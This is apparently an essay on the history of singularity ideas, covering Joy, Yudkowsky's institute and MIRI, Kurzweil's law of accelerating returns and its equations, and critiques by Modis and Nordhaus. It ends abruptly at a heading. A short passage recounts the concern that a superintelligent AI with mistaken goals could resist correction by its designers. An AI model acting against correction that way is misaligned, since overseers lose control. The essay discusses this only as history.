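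Joy feared robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but a replicator can multiply exponentially. Nuclear weapons had also required rare materials and large facilities, whereas Joy expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of a small group or a single person. He thought a breakthrough in molecular "assemblers", machines that build objects atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years. It has not happened, but his fear of a deliberately engineered plague did not depend on it.

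Joy rejected emigration into space as a way out because it would leave most people behind, and defensive shields because they would be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He proposed "relinquishment" instead, an agreement to give up certain kinds of research. His model was the abandonment of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before most other countries joined it in a treaty in 1972. The example is weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, much as one would expect from Vinge's argument about competition. Joy accepted that inspections would be even harder for technologies that companies develop for profit, and called an arms race perhaps the greatest risk.

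The article drew a great deal of attention. Sid Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted the "buzz" and a CNN interview when he replied to it that July. Some of Joy's friends were calmer. The computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil put humanity's chances of survival at "better than even", which still allowed for a large risk of disaster, and added that people had always accused him of optimism. Joy and Kurzweil held much the same view of technology's exponential growth and differed mainly over whether anyone should try to stop it.

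### The Singularity Institute and its summits

Yudkowsky wanted to get there faster. He reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people could work out life extension, nanotechnology and the rest for them, so building one should come first. His plan, as Goertzel describes it, was to build a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could make itself steadily smarter by rewriting its own code. Discussions on his mailing list for singularitarians led to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2000 with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins to speed up the arrival of AI.

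Within about eight months Yudkowsky began to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be a good one. A machine can be very good at reaching its goals even if those goals do not include human welfare. If its designers made a mistake about the goals, they might not be able to correct a system that could outthink them. So the institute turned from building AI quickly to working out how to build what Yudkowsky called "friendly" AI. On this view, faster progress in AI makes matters worse unless somebody works that out first.

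The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005. The following year Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University, with funding from Thiel. The *San Francisco Chronicle* described it as a "Bay Area coming-out party" for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human limits. The Extropy Institute's board dissolved it that same year, declaring its mission "essentially completed", but More and several former members of the list spoke at the summit.

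Seven summits took place between 2006 and 2012, most in the Bay Area and two in New York. Critics spoke as well as believers, including the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter at Stanford. Later speakers included Google's research director Peter Norvig, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner, the philosopher David Chalmers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Vinge spoke in 2008 and 2012. The 2011 summit brought together Ken Jennings, the quiz champion who had lost to IBM's Watson on television that February, and David Ferrucci, who led the team that built Watson.

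The meetings also put researchers in touch with investors and donors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke in 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who spoke in 2011, became a major donor to research on the dangers of AI.

Kurzweil was the only person to speak at all seven summits. The institute's best-known public event therefore relied heavily on a man who expected technological acceleration to bring abundance, while the institute's own research was based on the fear that superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

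### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate these positions by dividing singularity thinking into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, the futurist John Smart |
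| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes an equal mind, so the future beyond it is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, until physical limits intervene | Good, Yudkowsky |

Sandberg later sorted most uses of the word into three groups that match these schools. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the schools' core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law through the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099, for example, is predicting the work of minds that, on the strong event-horizon view, nobody can predict. The forecast also contradicts a strong intelligence explosion, because designers that think at the speed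 of transistors would not keep to a pace set by human engineers. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

Vinge's position passes this test better than the combined version does. He used the hardware trend to estimate when the Singularity would happen, but did not extend the trend beyond it. His window of 2005 to 2030 still partly relied on hardware improving smoothly until then.

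Yudkowsky compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which helps explain why he put little weight on trend lines. If each improvement leads on average to 0.99 further improvements, a chain that starts with one will produce about a hundred in total and then die out. At 1.01, it can grow until it reaches a physical limit. A chart of past chip performance can't show whether the average will be above or below 1, because human engineers have made the improvements so far. Yudkowsky had no measurement of it either. Hanson, who debated the question with him at length, also expected very fast change eventually, but thought it would be more gradual and would spread across many projects instead of starting inside one.

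This sets Yudkowsky's fear apart from Joy's. Joy was alarmed because he expected Moore's law to hold for another thirty years, so a stall in chip progress would have given him some relief. For Yudkowsky a stall would only postpone the problem, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be as dangerous in 2100 as in 2030.

### A new name

In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web address and the summit to Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that taught entrepreneurs to see accelerating technology as a business opportunity. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and continued to focus on the dangers of superintelligence.

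Their concern soon reached a wider public through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman all endorsed. Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts for his dates. Fisher and Severini doubt that this was a complete break with the two earlier writers. About 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted the surveys, and experts who take human-level AI seriously were probably more likely to respond. The survey results may therefore have been singularitarian expectations in a more respectable form. This objection applies to Bostrom's dates, not to his argument about goals and control.

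Donations to MIRI grew with interest in the subject and included grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. For most of its first decade under the new name, MIRI worked on the mathematics of keeping advanced AI under control. In 2023 the organisation, which had been founded to hasten the singularity, shifted its priorities to policy and public communication. In January 2024 it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems much better, the kind of prohibition that Vinge had said could not work. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argued for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers.

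## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who spoke at all seven Singularity Summits, was an inventor before he became a forecaster. His companies made machines that read print, recognised speech and synthesised music. In *celebrating* (2020), a selection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of his best-known book, he writes that most inventors fail because their timing is wrong, not because they can't get their inventions to work. So he began charting how fast computers, memory and communications were improving, for much the same reason that chip designers planned around future hardware.

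The charts led Kurzweil to a much broader claim, the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. He developed it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a long essay of 2001, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The law is meant to give a reason to expect growth after transistors stop shrinking, which Moore's law does not. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, shows how much he expects from the law by quoting his promise that people who reach the singularity will "live as long as we want".

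### Feedback and the "intuitive linear view"

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil bases the law on evolution, which uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next. DNA recorded designs that had worked, so later evolution went faster. Similarly, engineers design new computers on existing ones, whereas the first computer designers used pen and paper. In a second feedback loop, people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Kurzweil applies this reasoning to everything from the first cells to the internet, using a chart of milestones that the forecaster Theodore Modis later disputed.

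Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they take an "intuitive linear view", assuming that progress will continue at today's speed. The mistake is easy to make because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. During the 1980s, the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in the same amount of time, and seemed to have appeared suddenly.

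Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the speed of the year 2000, and that the first hundred of those years will take only twenty-five. Both figures somewhat overstate the acceleration, even on his own assumption. They match a calculation that applies the speed reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the speed rises smoothly, the century contains about 15,000 years of progress, and the first hundred take thirty. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a unit for a "year of progress", although computing at least has quantities that can be counted.

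### Five paradigms and 49 machines

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, so it doesn't apply to computers built before chips. Kurzweil instead plotted price-performance, measured in calculations per second per $1,000 in constant dollars, for 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. They belong to five paradigms, his term for different methods of doing the same job: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the points formed a line that bent upward, so growth was faster than exponential. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

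In Kurzweil's account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. As a method nears its limits, research money flows towards possible successors, one of which usually has a niche already. Around 1960, when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes and still maintain the vacuum, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios. The new paradigm starts its own S-curve as the old one flattens, and growth across the whole series of S-curves remains exponential.

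Kurzweil can therefore agree with the sceptics that every exponential within a single paradigm is an S-curve. But a series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if the timing is right. Suppose each paradigm multiplies price-performance by 1,000, or about ten doublings, before it runs out. If a new one takes over every twenty years, the average doubling time is two years. If a successor comes ten years late, the average for that stretch rises to three years. For the line to bend upward, as Kurzweil's did, paradigms have to arrive at ever shorter intervals or deliver ever larger gains.

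### The equations

Kurzweil turned the feedback argument into a small mathematical model. V is the power of computers per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size, so W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t), a plain exponential.

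Since his data bent upward, Kurzweil added the second feedback loop. Let spending on computation grow as exp(at), and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to spending multiplied by power. With k for the product of the constants, the equation becomes

dW/dt = k exp(at) W

Dividing by W and integrating from time 0 gives ln(W/W₀) = (k/a)(exp(at) − 1), and therefore

W = W₀ exp((k/a)(exp(at) − 1))

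This is a double exponential, with one exponential in the exponent of another. If k is 0.2 per year and spending stays constant, knowledge doubles every three and a half years and grows 55-fold in twenty years. If spending instead rises by about 5 per cent a year, knowledge grows almost 1,000-fold over the same period, and by the end it doubles every fifteen months.

The solution Kurzweil printed in 2001 raises a constant to a power proportional to t and then raises the result to another power proportional to t. These exponents multiply, so the combined exponent is proportional to t². This outgrows any plain exponential, but it is not the double exponential he called it, because its growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of by the same factor. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, has the right form apart from a constant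 factor. The error did not affect his forecasts, which came from a formula he fitted to data on real machines.

The fitted formula raises another problem for the model. In the formula, the growth rate of price-performance rises 3.4-fold per century. The model makes that rate proportional to spending, so spending should also have risen 3.4-fold per century, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Kurzweil put spending on computation at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. Working back at 1.2 per cent a year gives nearly $300 billion for 1900, when the industry consisted of tabulators and office calculating machines. Spending must have grown much faster than that, in which case the model predicts far more acceleration than the machines showed. One repair is to assume that each extra dollar bought less new knowledge as the century went on, but that would mean diminishing returns.

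The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who updates Kurzweil's chart, calls the trend "exogenous to the economy" in *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), meaning that economic conditions do not drive it. Kurzweil's equations imply that they do, because the curve stops accelerating if spending stops growing.

The result also depends heavily on how strongly power feeds back into progress. Suppose dV/dt = V^p, with V starting at 1. Kurzweil's first model corresponds to p = 1.

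| Feedback strength p | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | V = (1 + t/2)² | 36 at t = 10 |
| 1 | V = exp(t) | About 22,000 at t = 10 |
| 1.5 | V = 1/(1 − t/2)² | Infinite at t = 2 |

Kurzweil calls his assumption about feedback conservative because innovations multiply one another's effects rather than adding up. But if the feedback is even slightly stronger than he assumes, the model produces a finite-time singularity, which he considers and rejects in the 2005 appendix.

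He then derives the double exponential a second way, without assuming that spending grows. Bob Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet networking, held that the value of a network with n members is proportional to n². Kurzweil considers n log n more realistic, because doubling the size of the internet would not double its value to each user. Adding such a term gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, whose solution is also doubly exponential. Two different mechanisms therefore produce the same curve, and one of his main reasons for preferring it is that it fits past data. The equations show that such growth could happen, but they add little independent evidence that it will continue.

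Other measures of information technology also leave the question open. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* covers storage, bandwidth, calculation speed and the cost of each, and tests several forms of faster-than-exponential growth. The data were not sufficient to distinguish forms that reach infinity at a finite date from forms that never do.

### The forecast for 2023

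Kurzweil's fitted formula gives the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in a given year:

10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The forecast for 2023 starts with 3.4 raised to the power 1.23, which is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.03, so the forecast is about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the functions of a human brain would take the same number.

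For the years from 2000 onward, Kurzweil assumed the calculations would be those neural networks perform, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The blog post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) and its comments give prices and speeds for several chips on sale that year. The table compares them with the forecast and adds his own figure for a Google machine, 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. Neural networks can work with 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 values, so chips made for AI use them to calculate faster.

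| Hardware and type of calculation | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Times below 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090, ordinary arithmetic | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 190 |
| AMD RX 7600, ordinary arithmetic | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 130 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 80 |
| Google machine, Kurzweil's figure | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 80 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 24 |

With the full hundredfold allowance, the forecast for ordinary arithmetic is 10¹⁴, and the two gaming cards come within a factor of two of it. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 brings them closer still. That is impressive for a forecast made 22 years ahead, but the allowance is generous. Without it, the same formula gives 2.5 billion calculations per second for 2000, close to what an ordinary personal computer could do that year. The expected saving also did not fully appear, since the RTX 4090 does 8-bit calculations about eight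 times as fast as ordinary ones, not a hundred times.

Growth since 2005 is a cleaner test because a constant allowance cancels out. Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power, after inflation, as it did when the 2005 book came out. That is one doubling every sixteen months. The formula predicted growth of about 220,000-fold, with the doubling time shrinking from fourteen months to eleven. Actual growth was very fast, but it fell short of the prediction by a factor of about twenty.

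Growth in computing price-performance also stopped accelerating. In 2001, Kurzweil reported that it doubled every year, faster than the latest doubling time of sixteen months. In talks collected in *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that price-performance has risen 75-quadrillion-fold since 1939, an average of one doubling every eighteen months. The latest growth is thus only slightly faster than the average of the past 85 years. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the chart as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth is exponential at a roughly constant rate.

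Broader samples of hardware show slower growth. The research group Epoch AI studied 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would improve about 150-fold over eighteen years, compared with Kurzweil's figure of 11,200-fold. Much of the gap comes from differences in what is measured. Kurzweil uses the best machine of each period, and recent AI chips get much of their speed from calculating with less precise numbers, a gain that a measure of ordinary arithmetic leaves out.

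AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book, explains how Kurzweil arrived at 2045 as the date of the singularity. He estimated the capacity of all living human brains at 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would then have a billion times the capacity of humanity. He did not place the singularity in the early 2030s, when a year's production would only equal human capacity, because he thought that would not expand intelligence profoundly enough.

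Kurzweil's own formula doesn't reach 10²⁶ until about 2049. Starting from 1.3 × 10¹⁴ in 2023, doubling every sixteen months would reach it in about 2076, and doubling every two and a half years would reach it in about 2122. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing needs would shift his dates by only a few years, but this depends on fast growth. If the brain needs a hundred times less computing than he thought, the date is nine years earlier with sixteen-month doubling and almost seventeen years earlier at the slower rate.

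AI improved much faster than these hardware dates suggest. Companies bought far more chips, and researchers found better ways to use them, so progress did not have to wait for $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computing. Kurzweil's model already included spending, and some evidence supports including it. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites an estimate that the world's total capacity to process information by machine grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold over the next seven years and 130-fold over the seven after that. Total capacity can accelerate this way even when price-performance does not.

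### Lanier and Allen on software

Kurzweil agreed that fast hardware would not be intelligent by itself. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier doubted that software would keep up with hardware, and criticised Kurzweil in the essay *One Half a Manifesto*. In his reply, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil quoted Lanier's complaints that complex software is "brittle" and that computers respond to a key press more slowly than they did fifteen years earlier. He answered that automatic landing systems for aircraft work very reliably, and that anyone nostalgic for old computers should try using one. He added that programs remain slow because users keep asking them to do more.

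This last point is a partial concession to Lanier. If new features use up most of the extra speed, a thousandfold gain in hardware may make a computer only a little more useful.

Kurzweil's main answer was that scientists would copy the brain's methods. He expected scanners to improve exponentially and, by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells to record the brain's connections from inside. He argued that the task was manageable because the genome, which contains the brain's initial design, compresses to about 23 million bytes, much less than word-processing software takes up. But the genome is a set of instructions for growing a brain inside a living body, and short instructions can still be very hard to understand.

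In October 2011, Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in their article "The Singularity Isn't Near". Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs suitable software and that there are three ways to get it: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or a new design built from scratch. They thought none of these would succeed by 2045.

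Allen and Greaves's central idea was the "complexity brake". As scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories, so further understanding becomes harder to gain. They argued that duplicating the brain would not avoid this. In an analogy that also appears in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because one must also know how the parts work together. They added that Kurzweil's law was not a law of physics, and that such regularities can stop holding.

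Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen did not appear to have read the 2005 book. He pointed out that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from huge numbers of unpredictable small events. The comparison is only partly convincing, since physicists can repeat an experiment on a gas but technology has only one history. He had a better answer on software, citing a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000.

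The AI systems of 2023 to 2026 contradicted Allen on the most important point, because researchers built them by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, without first understanding or duplicating the brain. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, where nobody has a complete working model of a human brain, but AI didn't need such a model. As Kurzweil writes in the 2024 book, neural networks make it possible to solve problems without understanding them.

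Kurzweil was right that cheaper computing would make neural networks work. He recalls that in 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him that such networks needed more layers. Networks with many layers remained impractical for decades, and the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. But Kurzweil's preferred route to AI, copying the brain, was wrong. In a 2001 essay, he called it "the most compelling scenario". The same essay briefly described neural networks that would learn by reading all the world's literature, which is much closer to what happened.

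Lanier's objection is also much weaker now that language models can write substantial working programs. Training these models on more hardware did lead to better software. But his complaint about reliability still holds, because ordinary software still crashes and gets hacked, and the models make mistakes that are hard to predict or explain.

### The choice of machines and the next paradigm

Lanier also asked whether Kurzweil had chosen data points to fit the curve he wanted. Kurzweil replied that adding more machines made the trend clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought a 1901 calculator could compete with a 2001 computer. This reply supports the direction of the trend, which nobody seriously disputes, but doesn't address the upward bend, which depends much more on the choice of machines.

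Jurvetson explains in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that each dot on his version of the chart represents the machine with the best price-performance of its day. This rule is sensible for showing how much computing money could buy, but it is harder to apply to the early twentieth century, when machines did very different jobs and few could run a program.

The economist William Nordhaus built his own series, which is nearly flat on a logarithmic chart until the Second World War and steep after it. He estimated that performance per dollar improved perhaps tenfold in the whole century before the war, then grew by an average of 55 per cent a year between 1940 and 2001. Kurzweil's formula gives an improvement of about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. The main chart in Kurzweil's 2024 book starts in 1939, to make the machines easier to compare, and the remaining points lie close to a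 straight line.

The evidence for the cascade is also less clear than Kurzweil suggested when he told Lanier that plotting more machines on the chart revealed a separate S-curve for each paradigm. In his recent talks, he says that nobody can see on the chart where one type of hardware ends and the next begins. A smooth line shows that changes of technology did not interrupt growth for long, but it is weak evidence that each technology followed an S-curve.

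Other technologies raise a similar problem. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the law applied to "all of technology", but when Lanier brought up transport, Kurzweil answered that exponential growth applies specifically to information processing and communication. He suggested that transport had reached the top of an S-curve because phone calls and virtual meetings had met many needs that once required travel. That may be part of the reason, but it also means that a paradigm can flatten without a successor taking over, for decades at least.

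Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to succeed flat silicon chips, computing's fifth paradigm. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and thought that carbon nanotubes, already working in laboratories, might replace them. *Law of Accelerating Returns*, quoting his 1999 book, also names optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing as candidates. None of these has replaced silicon in ordinary computers. As he expected, manufacturers stack memory chips, and AI processors run huge numbers of calculations in parallel. But those processors still use transistors printed on silicon, so the fifth paradigm has lasted longer than he predicted, though it now improves more slowly.

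*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* describes graphics processors as a new paradigm. It forecasts that computing would become about ten times cheaper by 2030 if growth stayed exponential, but about 1,000 times cheaper if new paradigms kept increasing the growth rate. Commenters objected that transistors can't be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information always takes some energy. The author replied that chips could become much cheaper to make without becoming much faster, especially as demand from AI grew.

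Early evidence favours slower growth. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which followed the RTX 4090 in 2025, does about 27 per cent more ordinary arithmetic at a list price 25 per cent higher. If any improvement that keeps the trend going counts as a new paradigm, the law can explain every success after the event but cannot be used to predict when the next one will come. Computing went through four successful changes of paradigm in the twentieth century, which is a reason to expect a fifth, but not by any particular date.

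## Has progress as a whole accelerated? Milestones, research and economic growth

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would see as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the year 2000. Lists of major historical events seem to support this claim, but economic records mostly don't.

### Twenty-eight milestones

Early in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charted turning points in the history of life and technology, with the intervals between them shrinking towards the present. Much of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion.

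In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he took the events from timelines in about a dozen independent sources, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar and an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The lists had 302 entries in all, and Modis combined entries with closely grouped dates into single "canonical" milestones, ending up with 28. The first is the Big Bang, and the last three are clusters around 1900 (electricity, cars, aeroplanes), 1950 (nuclear energy, the transistor, the structure of DNA) and 1995 (the internet, the human genome).

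Lists of milestones contain many recent events partly because people remember them better. Modis's later milestones lie about 4,900, 2,400, 1,400, 540, 220, 100 and 50 years before 2000, so each is very roughly half as far back as the one before. A historian in 1900 who picked turning points 50, 100, 200 and 400 years back would have drawn much the same curve, with the turning points clustered just before 1900.

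The grouping adds to the effect, because Modis sorted the entries into time intervals that get longer further back in time. He counted the printing press, the discovery of the New World and the scientific method as one milestone, although they span about two centuries, while the two centuries before 2000 contain three milestones.

Modis raises this problem himself in an afterthought. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He concedes that fading memory could by itself explain the exponential pattern. In that case, the list can't support Kurzweil's forecast or the one Modis drew from the same data.

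### Modis's S-curve

To turn the dates into a measure of change, Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the change it brings multiplied by the wait until the next one. He also assumed that all 28 milestones are equally important, so a shorter wait means more change. The 50-year wait after 1900 gives 1/50, or 0.020, and the 45-year wait after 1950 gives 0.022. He then fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve.

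His exponential is a function of the number of milestones rather than of time. Change roughly doubles with each milestone, so each wait is about half as long as the last. The result is a finite-time singularity, in which a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022 and change would become infinite less than a year later.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
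| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis later checked the first three dates for which the exponential fit predicted milestones, given there as 2008, 2015 and 2018, and found none at any of them. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) counted five such dates that had passed without a milestone. The logistic fit puts the next milestone near 2033.

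Kurzweil's assumption that the rate of progress doubles every decade is milder than this exponential fit, but it also predicts too many milestones. It implies about eight and a half times as much progress from 1995 to the end of 2026 as from 1950 to 1995. There should then have been eight more milestones as important as the internet, but it is hard to name even three.

The evidence for the logistic curve is thin, however. The two curves fit the data about equally well except at the last point. Modis's forecasts imply that the exponential would place the final milestone about 29 years after 1950, but his list places it 45 years after. If he had dated it to 1979, when personal computers were spreading, it would have fallen on the exponential.

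Modis also argues more generally, in *There Will Be No Singularity*, that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He thinks a process cannot affect society very seriously until it has completed a tenth of its growth, and that the slowdown is hard to miss once it has completed about 13 per cent. If so, any trend that looks explosive today can grow only another seven- to tenfold. But computing was already changing society in 2005, and by Kurzweil's count its price-performance has since risen 11,200-fold.

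His record with S-curves is mixed. He fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and correctly predicted that they would level off in the mid-1990s at a little over 2 per cent of all deaths. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold before growth stopped. Nvidia's largest chip that year had about 7 billion, but each of the two chips in its Blackwell processor has 104 billion. He also thought American internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but more than 90 per cent of Americans are now online.

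Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI itself in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They fitted a series of S-curves to yearly counts of well-known AI systems and checked the result against counts of AI papers. They found that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental innovation. These counts measure activity in the field, which is a poor guide to what its systems can do. The data also end in 2023, just before the fitted peak in growth, which makes it hard to tell an S-curve from an exponential.

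### Does AI count as a milestone?

The obvious candidate for a 29th milestone is the series of AI systems that began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Modis wrote in 2012 that the importance of the internet became clear as it spread, and AI easily qualifies by that standard. If dated to 2022, the milestone would have come 27 years after the previous one. The exponential fit predicted a wait of 14 years and the logistic fit predicted 38, so the wait would be almost halfway between them. It would also be 11 years shorter than the shortest wait the logistic curve allows.

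Modis can avoid this result because he suggests that advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together make up the 2033 milestone, just as cars, electricity and aeroplanes share the one of 1900. If he averages the dates of the AI of the 2020s and whatever arrives in the 2030s, that AI supports his forecast instead of contradicting it. His contributors had their own ideas about what should count as a milestone. Boyer's list ended with two in the future: the devastation of the environment by human activity and the disappearance of humans.

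No authority decides such questions. A fairer test would be to collect new lists of milestones from people who don't know either forecast, preferably decades from now, when the 2020s no longer have the advantage of being recent.

### Nordhaus's tests

Economic output is a less arbitrary measure, because it weights each product by what people pay for it. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. That rate, roughly 2 per cent a year, doubles income every 35 years, and the amount added each year doubles at the same pace. If this growth continues, the twenty-first century will contain about 320 years of progress at the speed of 2000, far fewer than 20,000.

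Nordhaus (2017), an economist who also charted the falling cost of computing, examines whether the data suggest that economic growth is about to accelerate. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* argues that fast computers do not guarantee fast growth, because an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is below 1, the slow-growing inputs hold back the economy however cheap computing becomes. If it is above 1, computers and software can take over more and more of production, and because they also help produce more computers and software, growth accelerates without limit.

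In his simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years. Wages also soar, although workers receive a vanishing share of total income.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2015. Two gave weakly positive results, and four were negative or ambiguous. He defined the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, which would be a century or more away if the two positive trends continued.

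The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since revised the exercise in *Tracking the economic singularity*, which it updates every month. It keeps three of the six tests and adds others, such as interest rates and energy use, for a total of twelve indicators. In July 2026 the lab rated two indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall.

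| Nordhaus's test | Nordhaus's result | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could point either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
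| Faulty statistics hide rapid growth | Negative | Dropped: hard to measure |

A share can earn the top rating, "strong", just by rising as it did before, because the lab compares recent figures with a trend held flat from 2010. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trend.

Nordhaus's estimate of a century is also weaker than his other results. Capital's share of income was rising by about half a percentage point a year, and he extended that trend in a straight line until the share reached 80 per cent in about 2100, even though in his own model the rise speeds up as growth does. His negative result on productivity is more solid, since American productivity growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2014.

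In the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Robin Hanson accepted that the data contradict Nordhaus's model but pointed out that many other economic models of a singularity are possible. In Nordhaus's model, capital improves at a constant rate forever and computers gradually take over production. Good's intelligence explosion would instead start in research, and might barely show in national statistics until it was well under way.

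### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

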